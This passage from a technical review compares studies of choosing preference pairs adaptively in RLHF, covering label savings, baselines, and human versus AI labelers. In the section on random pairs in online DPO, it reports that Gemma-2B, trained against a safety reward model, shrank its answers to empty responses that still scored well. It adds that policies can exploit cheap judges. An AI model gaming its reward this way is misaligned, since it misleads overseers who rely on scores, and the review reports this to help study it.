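4. The team uses the 64 answers to adjust the reward model slightly, then uses the reward model to adjust the policy.

Reaching 20,000 labels takes about 313 passes through this loop. Training new models each time would be far too expensive, so the team keeps the current weights and changes them a little. Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small constant, ε, to the signal that trains the policy on each response:

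signal = P(the response beats its rival) − 1/2 + ε.

Without ε, a response with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of 0.3 and its rival gets −0.3. If ε were 0.05, they would get 0.35 and −0.25, so training would encourage the better response more than it discouraged the worse one.

The model of reward uncertainty takes little compute to run. Its 100 networks all use the features of one language model and together add less than 5% to the reward model's parameters. Each network has a fixed random part, as an epinet does. The language model also keeps learning, through a separate network that supplies the main reward score.

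Step 3 uses essentially the same rule that failed for Gleave and Irving and whose advantage faded in the 2024 experiment with Gemini Nano. One likely reason it works here is that the policy improves and writes fewer poor responses for the rule to select. In the 2024 experiment the policy stayed fixed, so the rule could keep selecting them.

#### How much of the saving comes from selection

The tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF. The online procedure, which picks its pairs at random, also did much better than offline RLHF. It used fresh responses, frequent updates and the constant ε, and it trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses, which takes no extra labels.

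Adaptive selection explains only the further gain from the information-directed procedure. The difference in reward-model design probably matters little, because Asghari and colleagues found that the more complex scoring network did not help the other procedures.

They conclude that online learning and selection each bring enormous gains. They plot a curve for each procedure but give a multiple only for the combined gain. The two gains multiply, so the split matters a great deal to a team that already collects fresh data. If the online procedure needed 50,000 labels to match the offline result, selection would account for only a factor of 2.5 in the total factor of 10.

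The comparison with the periodic procedure is of limited use for judging industrial practice, because that procedure replaces its policy only after every 25,600 labels. The tenfold saving was measured at 20,000 labels, when the procedure was still collecting its first round from the starting policy. Anthropic's weekly rounds in 2022 averaged about 4,400 comparisons, so a team working at that pace would have updated its policy four times by then.

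Some of the gain from selection may also come from avoiding pairs of responses with the same meaning. One example prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative, without reasons. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." If 12 of the 16 responses were positive and 4 were neutral, 60% of random pairs would contain two matching answers. Software that removed such pairs would capture part of the benefit without an ensemble.

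#### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues project that 1 million labels would do the work of 1 billion in offline RLHF. They fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to each procedure's results, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants, and then extended both curves.

The tenfold saving at 20,000 labels was measured, but the thousandfold saving at 1 million is a guess that depends heavily on b. Between those two points, the label budget grows 50 times, while the equivalent offline budget grows 5,000 times, from 200,000 to 1 billion. This requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed procedure as for the offline one. If the ratio were 1.8, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold. The curves also assume that win rates can keep rising towards 100%, and they extend to five times as many labels as the experiment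 had training prompts (200,000).

### Random pairs in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) found almost no benefit from adaptive selection. The team used online DPO to train four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and tested harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction following with 10,000 examples for each. Adaptive selection and random sampling had the same number of labels and 625 training steps of 64 pairs. Three reward models and several versions of GPT-5 served as judges.

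The selection rule closely followed that of Muldrew and colleagues. It first chose the prompts for which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs whose implied scores differed most. The baseline took random pairs from the current policy's responses.

On harmlessness and instruction following, random pairs gave the higher average win rate in 12 of 21 comparisons, including all six with GPT-5 models as judges. The table shows how much the results varied. Win rates are measured against the starting policy. The last column gives the average change in accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, which test whether the model has kept its general abilities.

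| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate: random, chosen | Change in accuracy, in points: random, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7%, 49.0% | +0.1, +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1%, 66.4% | +0.5, +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.9%, 61.5% | +1.2, +0.3 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9%, 97.4% | −12.4, −0.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7%, 43.9% | +1.1, −9.4 |

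With GPT-5 as judge, the policy trained on chosen pairs did no better than the model it started from.

Win rates could also be misleading. When the team trained Gemma-2B against a safety reward model, its responses shrank from an average of 206 characters until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet the win rate was still above 70%. An empty response is harmless, so a judge that scores only harmlessness can prefer it.

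Selection's effect on stability remains unclear because each result averages only three runs, and one failed run can change it completely. The team suggests that selection may prevent some of the collapses, as it did for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, but the last row of the table shows a collapse with chosen pairs and none with random ones.

#### Why selection might not help modern models

The team explains this by arguing that pretraining already gives modern models most of what they need. On this view, preference training mainly adjusts style, and it only needs a reasonably varied set of the model's own responses, which random sampling provides with almost no effort.

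This may well explain the results on these tasks, but the experiment tested only one selection rule. That rule scored just two responses per prompt, so it mainly chose which prompts to label, with little choice of responses. Other trials with modern models of a similar size found clear gains when a rule could choose from sixteen or more responses per prompt.

Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy also took 20 times as long with adaptive selection, at 181 seconds on an Nvidia H200 processor compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. At an assumed $3 an hour for the processor, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. That would be a large expense next to the price of a label from a small AI judge, but it is at most 3% of the cost of a cycle's human labels at $5 each.

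### Pairs with a clear winner

*ActiveUltraFeedback* found large gains with modern models, but not from choosing the most uncertain pairs. For each prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, and a rule picked two of those responses.

The best rules selected pairs of responses that might differ greatly in quality. DeltaUCB gives each response a range of plausible scores and picks the pair with the largest plausible gap. If response A's score is 2 ± 0.5 and B's is −1 ± 1, that gap is 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5. DRTS, a reversed form of double Thompson sampling, randomly draws two sets of scores and pairs the highest-scoring response in one set with the lowest-scoring response in the other.

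| How the pair was chosen | Gain for the policy | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, so selection cut the number of pairs needed by a factor of at least 6. The saving was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 chosen pairs to match reward models trained on the full dataset without selection, a factor of about 1.5.

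The team attributes the large policy gains to the less noisy training signal from pairs that differ clearly in quality. DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, so training on two strong answers provides little benefit.

The method in the last row of the table always pairs the same large model with the same small one and assumes that the large model wins, so it needs no labels. It produced the best DPO policy, but did badly for reward models and with two other training algorithms. For DPO on common tasks, much of the benefit seems to come from having strong and weak models in the candidate pool, which raises doubts about how much uncertainty estimates contributed.

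AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares responses, accounted for 56% of DRTS's average lead over random pairs. DRTS also led by smaller margins on the other three benchmarks, which cover mathematics, following instructions and truthfulness.

### Why the trials disagree

The table brings the trials together. Except in the row for Asghari and colleagues, the results compare selection with random pairs.

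| Trial | Model | Labels | Source of labels | Selection rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Two of about 0.8 billion parameters | Up to 768 | GPT-4 | Large gap in implied score | Win rate 1 to 6 points higher |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Gemini Nano | 40,000 | Reward model | Double Thompson sampling | About a tenth of the labels |
| Melo and colleagues | 7 to 140 billion parameters | About 24,000 | People (archive) | Uncertainty and new prompts | 33% fewer labels, 68% on news |
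| Shen and colleagues | 2 to 8 billion parameters | 125 to 1,000 per round | Reward model | D-optimal design | Best of eight methods |
| Asghari and colleagues | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Up to 200,000 | Reward model | Highest variance | A tenth of the labels of offline RLHF |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 625 steps of 64 pairs | Reward models, GPT-5 | Unpredictable prompts, large gaps | No consistent gain |
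| *ActiveUltraFeedback* | 8 billion parameters | 60,000 | AI judge | Large plausible gap in quality | A sixth of the labels or fewer for policies, two-thirds for reward models |

The choice of baseline explains some of the spread in reported savings. Offline RLHF is easier to beat than random pairs from the current policy, and random sampling from an archive full of repeated prompts is easier to beat than random sampling from new prompts. Asghari and colleagues put the savings in earlier work on selection at a factor of two to five, well below their own total.

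A selection rule can only choose from the responses in the candidate pool. Thirty different models produce both excellent and terrible answers to a prompt, and 100 samples from one model will usually include a few unusually good ones, but two samples from the same policy may hardly differ. A company that labels only its latest policy's responses would have a narrower pool than *ActiveUltraFeedback* did, unless it added responses from weaker models. Anthropic and Meta partly did this when they compared several versions of a policy.

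The labeling budget has no consistent effect on how much adaptive selection saves. In Muldrew et al.'s test on movie reviews, its advantage shrank as labels accumulated, probably because both policies were approaching the highest win rate the task allowed. Dwaracherla et al. and Asghari et al. both found that the saving grew with the budget. Their tasks covered a wide range of prompts, which left more room for improvement.

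How much adaptive selection saves depends most on how success is measured. Double Thompson sampling was the best rule with Gemini Nano but worse than random in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. In the Gemini experiment, the reward model only had to recognize the best of many responses from one model, so comparisons between likely winners were ideal training data. A reward model for general use must also recognize bad answers, which this rule seldom selected for the judge.

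The reward-model results from Melo and colleagues and *ActiveUltraFeedback* are probably the most relevant to a company that trains a reward model on human comparisons. Both show a saving of about a third, despite different data, rules and labelers. The match may be partly luck, but a third is a more cautious planning assumption than a tenfold saving. Under the break-even formula for vendor contracts, a saving of a third would justify choosing pairs adaptively within rounds already planned, but not necessarily adding rounds.

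### What AI labelers leave out, and what they change

Only Melo and colleagues used human labels, which people had provided years earlier. Answers were therefore available immediately in every trial. Nobody had to schedule labelers, check their work or pay them to wait, so the trials do not test the operational reasons for random batches.

A rough calculation suggests that delay alone would not rule out the loop that Asghari and colleagues used. If each batch of 64 labels came back after half an hour, as labels did in OpenAI's 2019 system, 313 batches would take about 157 hours, compared with 100 hours to collect 200,000 random labels at 2,000 an hour. But 64 labels would keep a large workforce busy for only a few minutes of each half hour. The labelers would need other work in between, and quality checks would have to fit within the same half hour.

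Human disagreement could also reduce the saving. The simulated labelers in the two Google experiments make random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. People also share habits, such as favoring copied text, and differ in what they value. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested selection on simulated control tasks using labels from a crowd of people. None of the methods did better with chosen queries than with random ones. The paper suggests that the crowd's preferences may have followed several distinct patterns that the reward models could not capture. Although the tasks did not involve language models, the result suggests that gains with simulated labels may not carry over to people.

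A company that uses AI feedback for actual training, and not just as a substitute for human feedback in experiments, can label fresh responses throughout training without waiting for answers or managing a workforce. This makes continuous updating practical, and continuous updating provides much of the gain over offline RLHF even if the pairs are random.

The low price of AI labels also weakens the case for selection. If generating and scoring a candidate pair costs as much as labeling it, choosing one pair from 16 is worthwhile only if its label is worth more than 17 random ones. The team could instead have the AI judge all the candidates. *ActiveUltraFeedback* included a method that did this, judging all 30 responses to each prompt and pairing the best with the worst. It raised the policy's score by 0.111 and the reward model's by 0.318, about as much as the best active rules did.

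Selection remains useful when the AI judge is expensive. The cost of GPT-4 limited how many rounds Muldrew and colleagues could run. They considered the cheaper GPT-3.5, but when it judged 50 test pairs twice, it gave the same answer on only about 60% of them, compared with more than 90% for GPT-4.

A policy can also learn to exploit a cheap judge, as the empty responses show. Teams still need human labels to catch such failures, and they could use selection to decide which comparisons people should label. Asghari and colleagues suggest that when responses are too complex for people to compare unaided, an AI system could explain why one is better and a person could check the explanation.

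Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote in 2024 that RLHF systems "typically explore passively", meaning that pairs of the model's responses are chosen at random for labeling. In 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to production by drawing prompts from an internal collection routinely used to train models after pretraining. But they used simulated labels, and they present the method as research and don't report using it in a released model.
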